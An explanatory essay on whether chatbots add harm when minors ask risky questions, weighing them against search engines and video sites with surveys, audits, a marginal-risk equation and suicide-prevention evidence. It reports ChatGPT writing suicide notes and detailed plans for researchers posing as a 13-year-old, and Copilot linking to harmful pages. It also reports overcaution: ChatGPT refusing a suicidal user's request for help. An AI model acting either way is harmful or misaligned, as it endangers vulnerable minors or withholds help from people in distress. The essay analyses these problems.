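# Do chatbots make freely available dangerous information more harmful to minors?

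## What changes when a minor asks a chatbot instead of searching?

Children and teenagers ask chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini about self-harm, extreme dieting, drugs, dangerous stunts and violence. They could also find much of the same information through a search engine or a video site, so people disagree about whether chatbots add to the harm.

The problem is slightly older than ChatGPT. In December 2021 a ten-year-old girl and her mother, Kristin Livdahl, were copying harmless exercises from a physical education teacher on YouTube. The girl wanted another, so she asked Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, for a challenge. According to the BBC's *Alexa tells 10-year-old girl…*, Alexa read out a dangerous electrical stunt that it had "found on the web". The stunt had circulated on TikTok and other sites for about a year. Livdahl shouted at the device and later said her daughter was too smart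 to try the stunt, and Amazon changed the software.

Information about the stunt was already public, and only the way the girl received it was new. Fire officers in Britain and the United States had warned against the stunt, and a page of search results might have shown their warnings next to it. The girl heard only a single spoken suggestion. She had also asked for a game, and might never have come across the stunt by herself.

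The *baseline* is what a minor would have used or done without the chatbot: a web search, a video site, a forum, a friend or nothing. *Counterfactual availability* is whether the same minor would have obtained equivalent information without the chatbot, which is a narrower question than whether the information exists somewhere online. *Added harm* is expected harm with the chatbot minus expected harm under the baseline. It can be negative, for instance when a chatbot directs a teenager towards help and a forum would have encouraged them to go ahead.

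### From question to screen

Before anyone types a query, a search engine uses software called a crawler to copy web pages, then builds an index of what each page contains. When a user searches, the engine pulls matching pages from the index and ranks them, using signals such as how well the text fits the query and how many other sites link to it. The user sees titles, addresses and short extracts, and on queries about suicide the large engines usually put a crisis line at the top. The user then has to pick a result, read it, go back, rephrase the query, and reconcile pages that disagree. *The New Shape of Search* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) describes this process of many steps, in which the searcher gathers and combines the information, as the standard model in research on information seeking.

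On a video site, the typed query matters less. The recommender, the software that chooses what to show next, also uses what the viewer has watched, how long they stayed and what similar viewers went on to watch. Typically, one stage narrows the catalogue to some hundreds of candidates, and another scores each one using predictions such as how likely this viewer is to watch to the end. The top-scoring videos appear on the screen, and the next one often starts automatically. A teenager can therefore come across a video of a dangerous stunt without searching for stunts, though they can still see who posted it and read the comments underneath.

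A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which fragment of a word comes next. Its developer then trains it further on examples and ratings of good answers, including refusals of dangerous requests. When the user sends a message, the software gives the model the whole conversation so far, along with instructions from the company that the user does not see and, in some products, notes saved from earlier conversations. The model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, the software picks one, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. The choice involves chance, so the same question can get a refusal one day and a full answer the next. The answer may not exist on any website, and the user can reply to it with another message.

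*Conversational delivery* here means answering questions directly in a dialogue the user can continue, instead of returning a list of links or videos.

Search engines and chatbots have become more alike. Google now places a written summary (an AI Overview) above many of its search results, and offers an AI Mode that gives longer answers. Chatbots also search the web. The model writes a query, the software fetches some pages and adds their text to the conversation, and the model uses that text to write an answer, often with links. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey by a group that studies and campaigns on children's media, found that 75% of American 9- to 17-year-olds had used AI summaries in search results and 67% had used chatbots. A comparison between chatbots and search therefore depends heavily on the type of search, because a teenager who reads only the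 summary is already relying on software to combine the information.

People still use chatbots and search engines somewhat differently. Iannelli and Ai, who work for the company Scrunch AI, tracked a panel of consenting web users in the United States and Great Britain during February 2026. Of the sessions in which people used a standalone chatbot, 34.1% included no visit to a search engine or any other outside page. When the same people searched without a chatbot, 19.5% of sessions stopped at the search engine. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the chatbot from the kind of question people take to it, the tracking missed chatbot use in phone apps, and the company has not disclosed the size of the panel. Still, the figures fit the idea that people check a chatbot's answer against other pages less often than they click through from a list of results. Most chatbot sessions did include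 other pages, very often ones the user had opened before turning to the chatbot.

### What might make an answer more harmful

In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published a test of ChatGPT in which its researchers posed as 13-year-olds. This was a *persona test*, a type of *audit*. In an audit, researchers send set questions to a system and score its responses, with no real user involved. In a persona test, they do this while posing as a particular user. To the objection that a search engine would turn up much of the same material, the group's head, Imran Ahmed, replied with separate claims: the chatbot makes a bespoke plan for the individual, and young people see it as a trusted companion (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*).

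One change is *synthesis*, the combining of material from many sources into one answer. Someone who searches for an extreme diet finds scattered pages of uneven quality, some of them from eating-disorder charities, and has to assemble a plan from them. A chatbot can do this in seconds, which saves effort but also removes a delay in which an impulse might have passed. Synthesis also affects *uplift*, which is how much better a person can complete a task with a chatbot than with the internet alone. The size of that gain depends on how good the person already was at searching and whether the combined answer is correct.

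*Tailoring* means fitting an answer to details the user has given, such as age, weight, mood or plans. A web page on dieting is written for a general audience, so a slight 13-year-old has to work out whether any of it applies to her. A chatbot can do that for her, which removes one obstacle to acting on the information. But a chatbot could also use details like her age as a reason to refuse or to answer differently, which a static page cannot do.

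A *follow-up* is a question from the user or the chatbot, or an offer from the chatbot, that continues the exchange. Suggested queries on a search engine and autoplay on a video site are similar, but a chatbot's follow-ups can build on everything the user has said. In the Center's test, ChatGPT offered further material unprompted nearly half the time. Follow-up is also the feature with the most obvious protective use, because a chatbot can ask why the user wants to know.

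A chatbot can also persuade, changing what the user believes or is willing to do. A list of links contains no argument for acting on any of them, although the linked pages may. A chatbot replies to doubts as they come up, in a friendly tone, for as long as the user continues. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told O'Brien and Ortutay that chatbots affect teenagers differently from search engines because their makers design them to feel human. Earlier research by his organisation had found that 13- and 14-year-olds were significantly more likely than older teenagers to trust a chatbot's advice. *Sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or validate the user instead of challenging them, would make such persuasion more harmful for a user who already believes that she ought to eat less or that nobody would miss her. It arises partly because people tend to rate agreeable answers highly and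 the model is trained on those ratings.

Chatbots can also strip information of its context. A web page shows who published it and when, may carry a warning, and competes with other results that contradict it. A chatbot answers in one even tone, and unless it includes the source and dissenting views, the reader has little to judge the answer by. Children may find it hard to question the answer themselves. In the Common Sense Media survey, only 35% knew that AI cannot tell true statements from false ones. Losing context can also reduce harm. On a forum that celebrates self-starvation, the surrounding context is the most dangerous part, and a chatbot that gives only the facts leaves out the encouragement. Chatbots also add context of their own. In the Center's test, ChatGPT typically opened with warnings, and often gave a crisis line, before providing the detailed plan.

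### Who is asking, and why

The requests considered here concern suicide and self-injury, eating disorders and extreme dieting, drugs and alcohol, dangerous stunts, and violence against others. The subject of a question is a weaker guide to how dangerous an answer would be than one might expect, because much depends on the state of the person asking.

A 14-year-old who hears the name of a drug at school might be curious about what it does. Without a chatbot, he might search for it, ask a friend, or forget about it by the evening. If a chatbot plainly explains what the drug does, including its dangers, the answer may well put him off. The risk is that the conversation moves on to how he might take it.

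A teenager who has already decided to do something dangerous will probably keep looking if one source refuses, so the availability of the information online is a stronger defence of the chatbot in this case. The chatbot might still save the teenager time, or correct a mistake that would have made the attempt fail. It might also interrupt the plan, which few web pages can do.

A girl who asks a chatbot about ways of hurting herself may care less about the information than about telling the only listener she has that she is in pain. A reply that contains only harmless facts can still fail her if it misses her distress.

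These states run into one another, sometimes within an hour, and all of them can produce the same opening question. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation of chatbots on simulated conversations with teenagers, uses clinicians' finer distinctions. It separates thinking about suicide from intending it, preparing for it and attempting it, and all of these from self-injury without a wish to die. The clinicians who worked on the evaluation also allowed for the way teenagers talk. When the chatbot asks about something the simulated teenager has held back, the teenager may say it outright, share part of it, hint at it or deny it, depending on the version. When indirect signs pointed to suicide risk, the chatbots failed to respond properly about half the time. The same ambiguity is harder for a search engine to resolve, because it usually receives only a few words and can't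 ask for more.

### How many minors ask

The most detailed figures come from the Common Sense Media survey of 1,204 American children in March 2026. Chatbot use rose with age, from 58% of 9- to 12-year-olds to 77% of 16- and 17-year-olds. In a newer survey by the same organisation, published in October as the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot. More than a third of 9-year-olds had used one, although the most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13. The two surveys drew different samples, so the lower figure is weak evidence of a decline.

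*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey from the autumn of 2025, found that 64% of 13- to 17-year-olds used chatbots, and that about three in ten of all teenagers did so every day. Fifty-seven per cent had used one to search for information, slightly more than had used one for schoolwork. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a much higher figure from the JED Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity: 90% of 5,500 students. But those students came from 21 schools and districts already enrolled with the charity, according to its *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, so they are a poor guide to the country.

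In the Common Sense Media survey, 57% of the children who had used any AI, or roughly half of all the children surveyed, had asked it for information or advice about their health or body. The share was 42% in the youngest group and 75% in the oldest. These figures count search summaries as AI and treat a question about acne the same as one about fasting, so they are an upper limit on the share of children who asked risky health questions, and the true share is probably much lower.

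Estimates of how many young people turn to chatbots with personal problems vary widely, mostly because the surveys asked different questions. McClain and colleagues found that 12% of teenagers had used them for emotional support or advice. The University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress* reports that about 21% of nearly 40,000 Ontario students had sought help with feelings or advice about relationships. Common Sense Media asked more broadly about "discussing your feelings or personal problems", which 37% of the children who used AI had done, or a little under a third of the whole sample. The trend is clearer. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) found that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had turned to a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier.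 The rate was lower among those under 18.

None of these figures measures requests for dangerous information, but they show that many of the children who bring personal trouble to a chatbot are already struggling. According to NPR, students in JED's data who used AI while in emotional distress reported worse mental health and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts. Kayla Anderson, who led the research, cautioned that the data cannot show whether the chatbots contributed to these problems or whether unhappy students seek them out.

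The surveys also suggest that many children would otherwise ask a person. In the Common Sense Media survey, 73% said they would go first to a trusted adult with questions about their health or body, and 12% to a chatbot, though among daily users of AI 27% chose a chatbot. For feelings and personal problems, only 5% would go to a chatbot first, compared with 16% of the children who were least happy with their lives. In RAND's survey, 63% of the young people who had taken such problems to a chatbot had told nobody that they did.

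## When does "it is already online" show that an answer adds no harm?

The usual defence of a chatbot that has given someone dangerous information is that the person could have found it anyway. OpenAI used this defence in April 2026, when Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's part in a shooting that had killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University a year earlier. Prosecutors had read conversations between ChatGPT and the man accused of the attack. Kate Waters, a spokeswoman, said that OpenAI bore no responsibility, that ChatGPT had not encouraged anything illegal or harmful, and that the facts in its answers "could be found broadly across public sources on the internet" (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*). The company repeated the statement when a victim's widow sued, according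 to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*.

Brown's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, defends OpenAI at more length. The suspect had allegedly asked ChatGPT about guns, activity on campus and past shootings. Brown argues that a basic search would have answered all of these questions, and that it is silly to imagine the attack depended on ChatGPT. In Brown's view, if the chatbot had refused, a motivated criminal would have looked elsewhere, and people with harmless reasons for asking would have lost a useful source. Brown also argues that if OpenAI reported more users to the police, officers would have to sift through useless reports and people would move to other chatbots, some outside the United States.

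The suspect was an adult, aged 20, at the time of the shooting. Brown's defence also assumes a determined attacker, but many of the minors who ask chatbots risky questions are only curious.

### The argument in full

The argument needs more than the claim about public sources. Written out, it runs:

1. The information in the chatbot's answer is publicly available elsewhere.
2. A minor who gets it from the chatbot would otherwise have found equivalent material.
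3. The minor is no more likely to come to harm after the chatbot's answer than after finding the material some other way.
4. The chatbot does not lead anyone to ask who would not otherwise have looked.
5. Therefore the answer adds no harm.

The conclusion follows if all four premises are true. People tend to state only the first and then draw the conclusion. To get from "available" to "would have found it", they also have to assume that small obstacles, such as having to think of the right search terms or read several pages that disagree, make no difference. Brown makes that assumption when she says a motivated criminal would not give up. OpenAI's remark that ChatGPT did not encourage anything illegal concerns a different premise, about how likely harm is after the answer. The company's statement included no evidence that the suspect would have looked for the same information elsewhere.

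Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate and Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media argued to O'Brien and Ortutay that chatbot answers do add harm, mostly because of their form. If they are right that a teenager is more likely to act on a personal plan from a humanlike companion than on a web page, the chatbot adds harm even if she would have found every fact in the plan by herself.

Ahmed also disputed that everything ChatGPT produced was already online. It had written suicide notes for an invented girl, one addressed to her parents and others to her siblings and friends. A search engine might find notes that other people have written, but not one addressed to her own family, so the claim about public sources doesn't cover this kind of output. Such a note contains hardly any information in the ordinary sense, and any harm would come from how writing or reading it affects her state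 of mind.

Neither side estimated how much harm a chatbot's answers add. The Center tested only ChatGPT, so its count of dangerous answers cannot show how much worse they were than a page of search results. OpenAI and Brown did not estimate how many people who receive such answers would have found the material without a chatbot.

### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *marginal risk* for the extra risk that a model creates beyond what people could already do with existing technology, such as web search, or with more restricted models. The paper is about open models, which anyone can download and modify, and about deliberate misuse such as scams and cyberattacks. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) applies the idea to search, arguing that researchers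 should compare AI in search with existing web search instead of judging it in isolation.

Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing whether a model adds risk. An analyst names the threat, including who might carry it out and with what resources, then describes the risk that exists without the model and the defences already in place. After that, the analyst looks for evidence that the model adds to that risk, asks how easily people could defend against the addition, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. The researchers scored seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They concluded that those six could not show an increase in risk by themselves, not that the risks were small.

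This framework contains the most careful version of the "already online" argument. Kapoor and colleagues say that a model duplicates an existing risk if it repeats biological information that anyone can read on Wikipedia. But they also give an example of a model adding risk to something people could already do. People had long used Photoshop to make fake sexual images of others. The researchers still judged the marginal risk from open image models to be considerable, because the models made such images much easier for non-experts to produce and users could adapt them to depict a particular person. Ahmed also criticized ChatGPT for its ease of use and tailoring.

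How much harm an answer adds depends heavily on what it is compared with. If teenagers would otherwise use another company's chatbot, each company can truthfully say that its own refusal would change little. But all the chatbots together might still add a great deal of harm compared with ordinary search alone.

The framework also fits minors imperfectly. It deals with people who set out to misuse a model, whereas a girl who asks about starving herself is the person at risk, and a child who copies a stunt may intend no harm. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of and does not weigh risks against benefits. Leaving out the benefits could reverse the answer for a chatbot that might talk a teenager out of something dangerous.

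### Putting the comparison into numbers

The comparison can take the form of an equation. Let *N* be the number of minors who ask a chatbot a risky question, and *a* the share of them who would otherwise have found equivalent material. Let *c* be the chance that a minor comes to harm after the chatbot's answer, *s* the chance after finding the material through a search, and *z* the chance with neither. Then:

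added harm = *N* × [*c* − (*a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *z*)]

The part in round brackets is the average risk under the baseline. A share *a* of the minors would have found the material and faced the risk *s*, and the rest would have faced the risk *z*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 minors ask a chatbot and 70% of them would otherwise have found equivalent material by searching. The chance of harm is 1% after a search and 0.1% with neither a search nor a chatbot answer. Without the chatbot, we would expect 7 cases of harm among the 700 who search and 0.3 among the other 300, for a baseline of 7.3. The table shows what happens for three values of *c*, and what would happen if all the minors would have found the material anyway.

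| Chance of harm after the chatbot's answer | Expected cases with the chatbot | Added harm if 70% would have found the material | Added harm if all would have found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | +2.7 | 0 |
| 1.5% | 15 | +7.7 | +5 |
| 0.5% | 5 | −2.3 | −5 |

Even when everyone would have found the material, added harm is zero only if the chatbot's answer is exactly as dangerous as the search. The reason is easier to see if one rearranges the equation:

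added harm = *N* × [(*c* − *s*) + (1 − *a*) × (*s* − *z*)]

The first term, *c* − *s*, is the effect of getting the material from a chatbot instead of a search. The second is the effect of giving it to minors who would not have found it. With the invented figures, the second term adds 2.7 cases in every row, while the first adds 5, removes 5 or makes no difference, depending on the row. Evidence that the information is easy to find lowers our estimate of the second term but doesn't change the first.

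The way a chatbot answers can also reduce harm. A chatbot that responds to distress, corrects a dangerous mistake or persuades a teenager to talk to someone could make *c* lower than *s*, preventing harm even among teenagers who could have found everything online. A company that credits its warnings and crisis lines with protecting users can't consistently dismiss bad effects by saying that the way a chatbot answers makes no difference. The second term can also be negative, because some information protects people. If plain facts about a drug put more teenagers off than they tempt, then *s* is lower than *z*, and giving those facts to teenagers who would never have searched prevents harm.

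The equation assumes that all the minors who ask are equally vulnerable to the answer, so it may exaggerate the added harm. Those who would have searched on their own are probably more determined than the rest. Suppose that for the 700 who would have searched, the chatbot is exactly as risky as a search, but that only 0.3% of the other 300 come to harm after its answer. The added harm is then 300 × (0.3% − 0.1%), or 0.6 cases, instead of the 2.7 in the first row of the table. The argument can therefore fail for many minors while the chatbot adds little harm, provided that those it newly reaches are mostly the curious ones.

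A chatbot may also change *N*. Suppose its follow-up offers lead another 200 minors to a subject they would never have looked up, and they face the same 1% risk as those in the first row. They add 200 × (1% − 0.1%), or 1.8 cases, which brings the total from 2.7 to 4.5. The girl who asked Alexa for a challenge belongs in this group. A good answer can also reduce *N* if it settles a teenager's worry and leaves them no reason to ask again.

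Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a ratio instead of the difference used in this equation. They divide how well people perform a harmful task with AI by how well they perform it with ordinary tools such as web search. A ratio of 1 means the AI made no difference. If people could not do the task at all without AI, the ratio is infinite, and the researchers treat that as a warning that the AI has given someone a new ability. The warning makes sense for a catastrophic weapon. For a risk spread over many teenagers, however, the difference in expected cases is more useful, because a ratio can look alarming when almost nobody comes to harm. Vaccaro and colleagues also point out that red-team reports, which describe deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, rarely include a test of what a motivated person could have done with a search engine. The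 Center's test of ChatGPT also lacks this comparison.

### Hazards in information that is already public

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) rejected the idea that public information can do no further harm. He defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Some of the hazards he listed depend on the facts themselves, such as the design of a weapon, while others depend on who notices the facts and how they are presented.

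He called one of them an *attention hazard*, in which pointing out a potent idea can raise the risk even when the idea is already known. He reasoned that someone who wants to do damage has countless methods to choose from and has to work out which would succeed. Anyone who draws attention to the most effective ones shortens that search. A chatbot can do this when it narrows a large subject to a few options, even if every option was on a public website. Drawing a child's attention to a dangerous idea can also add risk when the child wasn't looking for one, as happened with the stunt.

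An *evocation hazard* comes from the way someone presents information. Bostrom's example is a vivid description, which can trigger psychological processes that a dry account of the same event would not. He also described a *template hazard*, in which people imitate a bad role model, sometimes without noticing. Either hazard could make *c* differ from *s* even when the facts are identical. Both also apply to the baseline, since a video of a popular boy doing a stunt is probably a stronger template than a paragraph of text from a chatbot.

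Bostrom catalogued the hazards but did not try to estimate how common or serious they were. He also left out false information, so his definition doesn't cover a chatbot's errors, though they could hurt a teenager just as badly. He warned that attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because secrecy suggests that the idea is valuable. His example was *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A refusal might likewise make a subject more attractive to a teenager, which would count against refusing even where an answer carried some risk.

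### Do small obstacles stop anyone?

Research on suicide prevention offers some evidence on whether small obstacles matter, because one of the main strategies for preventing suicide is to make dangerous objects harder to get. In September 1998 the United Kingdom limited how much of a common painkiller shops could sell in one pack. The medicine stayed cheap and widely available, so this was a small obstacle. The government acted partly because of interviews with people treated in hospital after overdoses, many of whom described acting on impulse with medicine already in the house.

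Hawton, Simkin and colleagues (2004), in *UK legislation on analgesic packs*, found that suicide deaths from the restricted types of painkiller fell by 22% in the first year. The main long-term evaluation, *Long term effect of reduced pack sizes…* (Hawton, Bergen and colleagues, 2013), compared deaths in England and Wales up to the end of 2009 with the number projected from the trend between 1993 and September 1998. It estimated 17 fewer deaths per quarter (95% confidence interval 9 to 25), or about 765 fewer over eleven and a quarter years, which was 43% below the projection. The estimated reduction was 35% under the more cautious assumption that deaths would not have kept rising without the law.

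Critics doubted that the law was responsible. Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed (2007), in *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations…*, agreed that deaths had fallen, from 8.8 per million people in 1997 to 5.3 in 2004. But deaths from another painkiller and from a group of prescription medicines had fallen similarly, which suggested a wider decline in fatal poisonings. Buckley and Gunnell (2007), in *Does Restricting Pack Size…*, replied that these were poor comparisons, because the law had restricted the other painkiller too and doctors had been switching patients from the older prescription medicines to less toxic ones. They also noted that failing to rule out chance does not show that the law had no effect.

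Even so, Buckley and Gunnell thought the effect was much smaller than people had hoped, perhaps because of weak enforcement. They cited a London study in which 46% of overdose patients had bought potentially toxic amounts in ways that went against the spirit of the rules. Researchers in Scotland found no effect on deaths.

Hawton and colleagues' later evaluation addressed part of the criticism by adjusting for the fall in other poisoning deaths and in suicides generally, which barely changed the estimate. Manufacturers began to change the packs in January 1998. When the researchers used that date as the starting point, deaths still fell significantly, but the sudden drop disappeared. Better hospital treatment may also explain some of the decline. Gunnell worked on both the reply to the critics and the evaluation, so the two are not wholly independent. The law probably saved lives, though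 perhaps fewer than the main estimate. The evidence counts against the claim that people who want something dangerous will always get round a small obstacle.

Larger obstacles have had clearer effects. Buckley and Gunnell point to England and Wales, where deaths from one method of suicide fell by 80% to 87% after a change in household supplies made it much less lethal. In Sri Lanka, the total suicide rate halved over ten years that coincided with a ban on a few highly toxic products, which suggests that many people did not switch to another method. But these changes removed the most lethal means almost entirely, a much larger obstacle than having to read a few more web pages.

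### Objects and information

Obstacles to getting an object or information both cause delay, which matters if the impulse is short. *Self-poisoning … in England* describes interviews with patients, most of whom had thought about the overdose only very briefly beforehand. For a teenager in a similar state, the delay that a chatbot removes might have been long enough for the impulse to pass.

However, the pack limits seem to have worked partly in a way that has no close equivalent for information. Hawton and colleagues report that hospitals in England saw no decline in patients with non-fatal overdoses of the painkiller after the law, but the overdoses became smaller. The law apparently left many people's decisions unchanged and reduced the damage by limiting how much medicine they had to hand. Leaving a detail out of an answer might sometimes make an attempt less dangerous, but it limits physical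 injury less reliably than restricting the medicine itself.

Information is also easier to replace than a product. Buying more of the product takes money and usually a trip to a shop, while a teenager who gets a refusal can try another chatbot or a search engine within seconds. Once she has learned something, she can use it again or tell a friend, so an obstacle has to stop her before she learns it.

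In some cases information isn't the main barrier. Kapoor and colleagues make this point about biological attacks, where they think precautions at later stages may be more effective. Risks to minors vary in how much they depend on information. For a dangerous stunt, the idea may be nearly all a child lacks, since the materials are often in the house. For a teenager planning violence, access to a weapon may matter much more than information. A girl who is starving herself already knows how to eat less, and a detailed plan may matter to her mainly because it sets targets and seems to give her permission.

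An obstacle to information can also send someone to a worse source. A limit on pack sizes may mean that a customer goes home with less medicine, but a chatbot's refusal may send a teenager to a forum where strangers encourage her to harm herself. She would then be at greater risk than if the chatbot had answered carefully. The benefit of delaying her therefore has to be weighed against the harm of what she is likely to find when she searches.

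## What do search engines, video sites and chatbots return for the same risky question?

A teenager who uses a search engine instead of a chatbot may find help, encouragement or practical details, depending on the engine and the search terms. Researchers ran the same ten queries about suicide on search engines in 2021 and on chatbots in 2024, so the two audits allow a fairly direct comparison. Anna Van Meter and Victoria Cosgrove, who work in child and adolescent psychiatry, took part in both.

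### What search engines return

*How Search Engines Handle Suicide Queries* (Borge, Cosgrove and colleagues, 2021) examined 1,200 results from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo, which promotes itself as more private. Some of the queries were popular with the public, and others came from people who had typed them before a hospital admitted them for suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The researchers entered each query in English and Spanish on each search engine and recorded the first 20 results. They counted a page as harmful if either of two assessors judged that it encouraged or facilitated suicide, or discussed options for it. They did not count pages that gave information about overdoses to keep people safe, although a reader could misuse it.

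By this standard, 7% of Google's results were harmful, compared with 22% of Bing's and 19% of DuckDuckGo's. The share that encouraged suicide was 4% on Google, 10% on Bing and 8% on DuckDuckGo. All three engines drew on the same public web, but harmful pages were about three times as common near the top of Bing's results as Google's. The fact that a page is online is therefore a poor guide to how likely someone is to see it.

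These averages combine English and Spanish results. On Bing, the harmful share was 18 percentage points lower in Spanish than in English, which implies that about 31% of the English results were harmful. DuckDuckGo's English results were also harmful more often than its average, while Google's barely differed from its average. On Bing and DuckDuckGo, the harmful share was about 20 points higher for queries about a particular method than for general queries, but it was not higher on Google.

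A crisis line appeared in 11 of the 20 searches on Google, 7 of 20 on Bing and 2 of 20 on DuckDuckGo. Across the three engines, 16 of the 30 English searches brought one up, compared with 4 of the 30 Spanish ones. The one query that expressed despair without mentioning suicide never brought one up, and queries about a particular method did so less often than general ones. Borge and colleagues suspected that the engines relied on simple lists of keywords. Such lists would miss some of the people in most danger, since those who search for a specific method may be closer to an attempt.

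Bing also offered follow-ups, suggesting about 34 related searches in English, 44% of which led towards self-harm or harming animals. The harmful suggestions appeared after the specific and despairing queries, while the general queries brought suggestions that led towards support. Some of the harmful pages also included support information. Nearly three-quarters of the pages from Quora, a question-and-answer site, did so, compared with 17% of all the pages. A chatbot that summarised such a page could easily leave the support information out.

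*One Click Away* (Jussim, Finkelstein and colleagues, January 2024), a much larger study commissioned and published by the British communications regulator Ofcom, ranked the engines differently. It examined 37,647 results from five search engines for 30 search terms, ten each for self-injury, suicide and eating disorders. The researchers ran web, image and video searches from a British internet address in March 2023. For web searches they turned off SafeSearch, a filter for explicit results that a child's device might well have on. Of the results, 22% celebrated, glorified or gave instructions for self-injury, suicide or eating disorders, and another 22% tried to prevent them.

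This time Google had the highest share of harmful results, at 26%, and the other engines ranged from 19% to 23%. Google also had the most results aimed at prevention. The studies differ in too many ways to show that Google had got worse. Jussim and colleagues included images, which were harmful more often (28%) than web pages (20%) or videos (16%), and they counted glorification as well as encouragement and practical discussion. The harmful share was 12% for suicide alone and 29% for eating disorders. Two coders working independently put a result in the same category only 69% of the time, so the researchers described their percentages as approximations.

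The choice of search terms mattered more than the choice of engine. Coded terms, which people in these communities use to recognise each other and avoid filters, accounted for about 19 of the 22 percentage points, and ordinary words for the other 3. A curious 12-year-old who types an ordinary phrase will therefore mostly see prevention pages and irrelevant ones, while a girl who has learned an online community's vocabulary can reach much worse material in one click. In the equation for added harm, *a*, the share of minors who would have found equivalent material anyway, is probably lower among curious children than among those who know the coded terms.

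### The same ten queries on chatbots

*The Goldilocks Zone* (Van Meter, Wheaton and colleagues, 2025) tested the ten queries in English on five AI tools between February and May 2024. The tools were the free ChatGPT 3.5, the paid GPT-4, a version of GPT-4 that a health institution ran for its staff, Google's Gemini, and Microsoft's Copilot, opened through Bing. The researchers entered each query three times in every tool, in a new conversation each time, which gave 30 responses per tool. Two clinical psychologists then assessed all 150 responses.

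Harmful content appeared in 8 responses, or 5%. All 8 came from Copilot, which wrote a summary and attached links to web pages. Most of the harmful content was in the links. In one case, Copilot declined to give the information in its own text but linked to pages that contained it. In another, Copilot's text included harmful details.

| System | Year | Harmful content | Crisis line |
|---|---|---|---|
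| Google | 2021 | 7% of results | 55% of searches |
| Bing | 2021 | 22% of results | 35% of searches |
| DuckDuckGo | 2021 | 19% of results | 10% of searches |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 2024 | 0 of 30 responses | 0 of 30 responses |
| GPT-4 | 2024 | 0 of 30 responses | 0 of 30 responses |
| GPT-4, institutional version | 2024 | 0 of 30 responses | 0 of 30 responses |
| Gemini | 2024 | 0 of 30 responses | 29 of 30 responses |
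| Copilot | 2024 | 8 of 30 responses | 7 of 30 responses |

The 5% is an average across tools with very different results. Four of them produced nothing harmful, while Copilot produced harmful content 27% of the time, which looks similar to the rate for the search engine it was attached to.

The chatbots were safe partly because they said little. Most responses (79%) were sympathetic and encouraged the user to seek help, but only 24% (36 responses) gave a crisis line, and 29 of those came from Gemini. Only 4% included anything from evidence-based treatments, such as making a safety plan, and 11% asked the user a question. Van Meter and colleagues also asked ChatGPT how to think more positively while depressed, and it gave a detailed plan based on established therapy. When they asked almost the same question but described themselves as suicidal, ChatGPT said it could not help and told them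 to talk to someone. The researchers thought the developers had been too cautious, perhaps because they feared legal liability, and that people in the worst distress therefore got the least from the chatbots.

### How fair is the comparison?

In the two audits, chatbots did better than search engines on harmful content. ChatGPT in 2024 would have answered one of these queries with a short, kind refusal, while Bing in 2021 would have listed several harmful pages. For a teenager who would otherwise have used a search engine, the chatbot's answer could well have reduced the risk. However, ChatGPT never showed a crisis line, whereas Google showed one in about half of its searches.

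The two sets of percentages measure different things, however. Search users choose which results to open from a list, while chatbot users get a single answer and will probably read all of it. Someone who opened three of Google's 2021 results at random would have had about a 20% chance of opening at least one harmful page, compared with about 53% on Bing. But people don't choose at random. A frightened teenager might pick the charity at the top of the list, while one looking for a method would pick the page that seemed to offer it.

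The same problem affects the comparison between Copilot and Bing. A Copilot response counted as harmful if it contained a single harmful link. A list of 20 Bing results contained four or five harmful pages on average, so if the 2021 researchers had judged whole lists by that rule, Bing would probably have counted as harmful far more than 27% of the time. Copilot may have been much safer than a page of Bing results but still much less safe than a chatbot that attached no links.

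The audits were also three years apart. Search engines may have improved by 2024, which would make the comparison too favorable to the chatbots. The companies have since replaced the chatbot models with far more capable ones that give fuller answers.

Ten queries are a small sample, and repeating them adds little when a chatbot gives nearly the same response each time. If ChatGPT gave harmful answers to one in twenty questions of this kind, a set of ten would still have a 60% chance of producing none. The queries were also short phrases that people had typed into search engines, whereas people tend to write longer messages to a chatbot and explain their situation.

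Neither team posed as a minor. The 2021 searches ran in a private browsing window, and most of the 2024 tests used new accounts with default settings. The researchers also stopped after one question, so the results don't show what happens when a teenager gives her age and keeps talking, as testers did for the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

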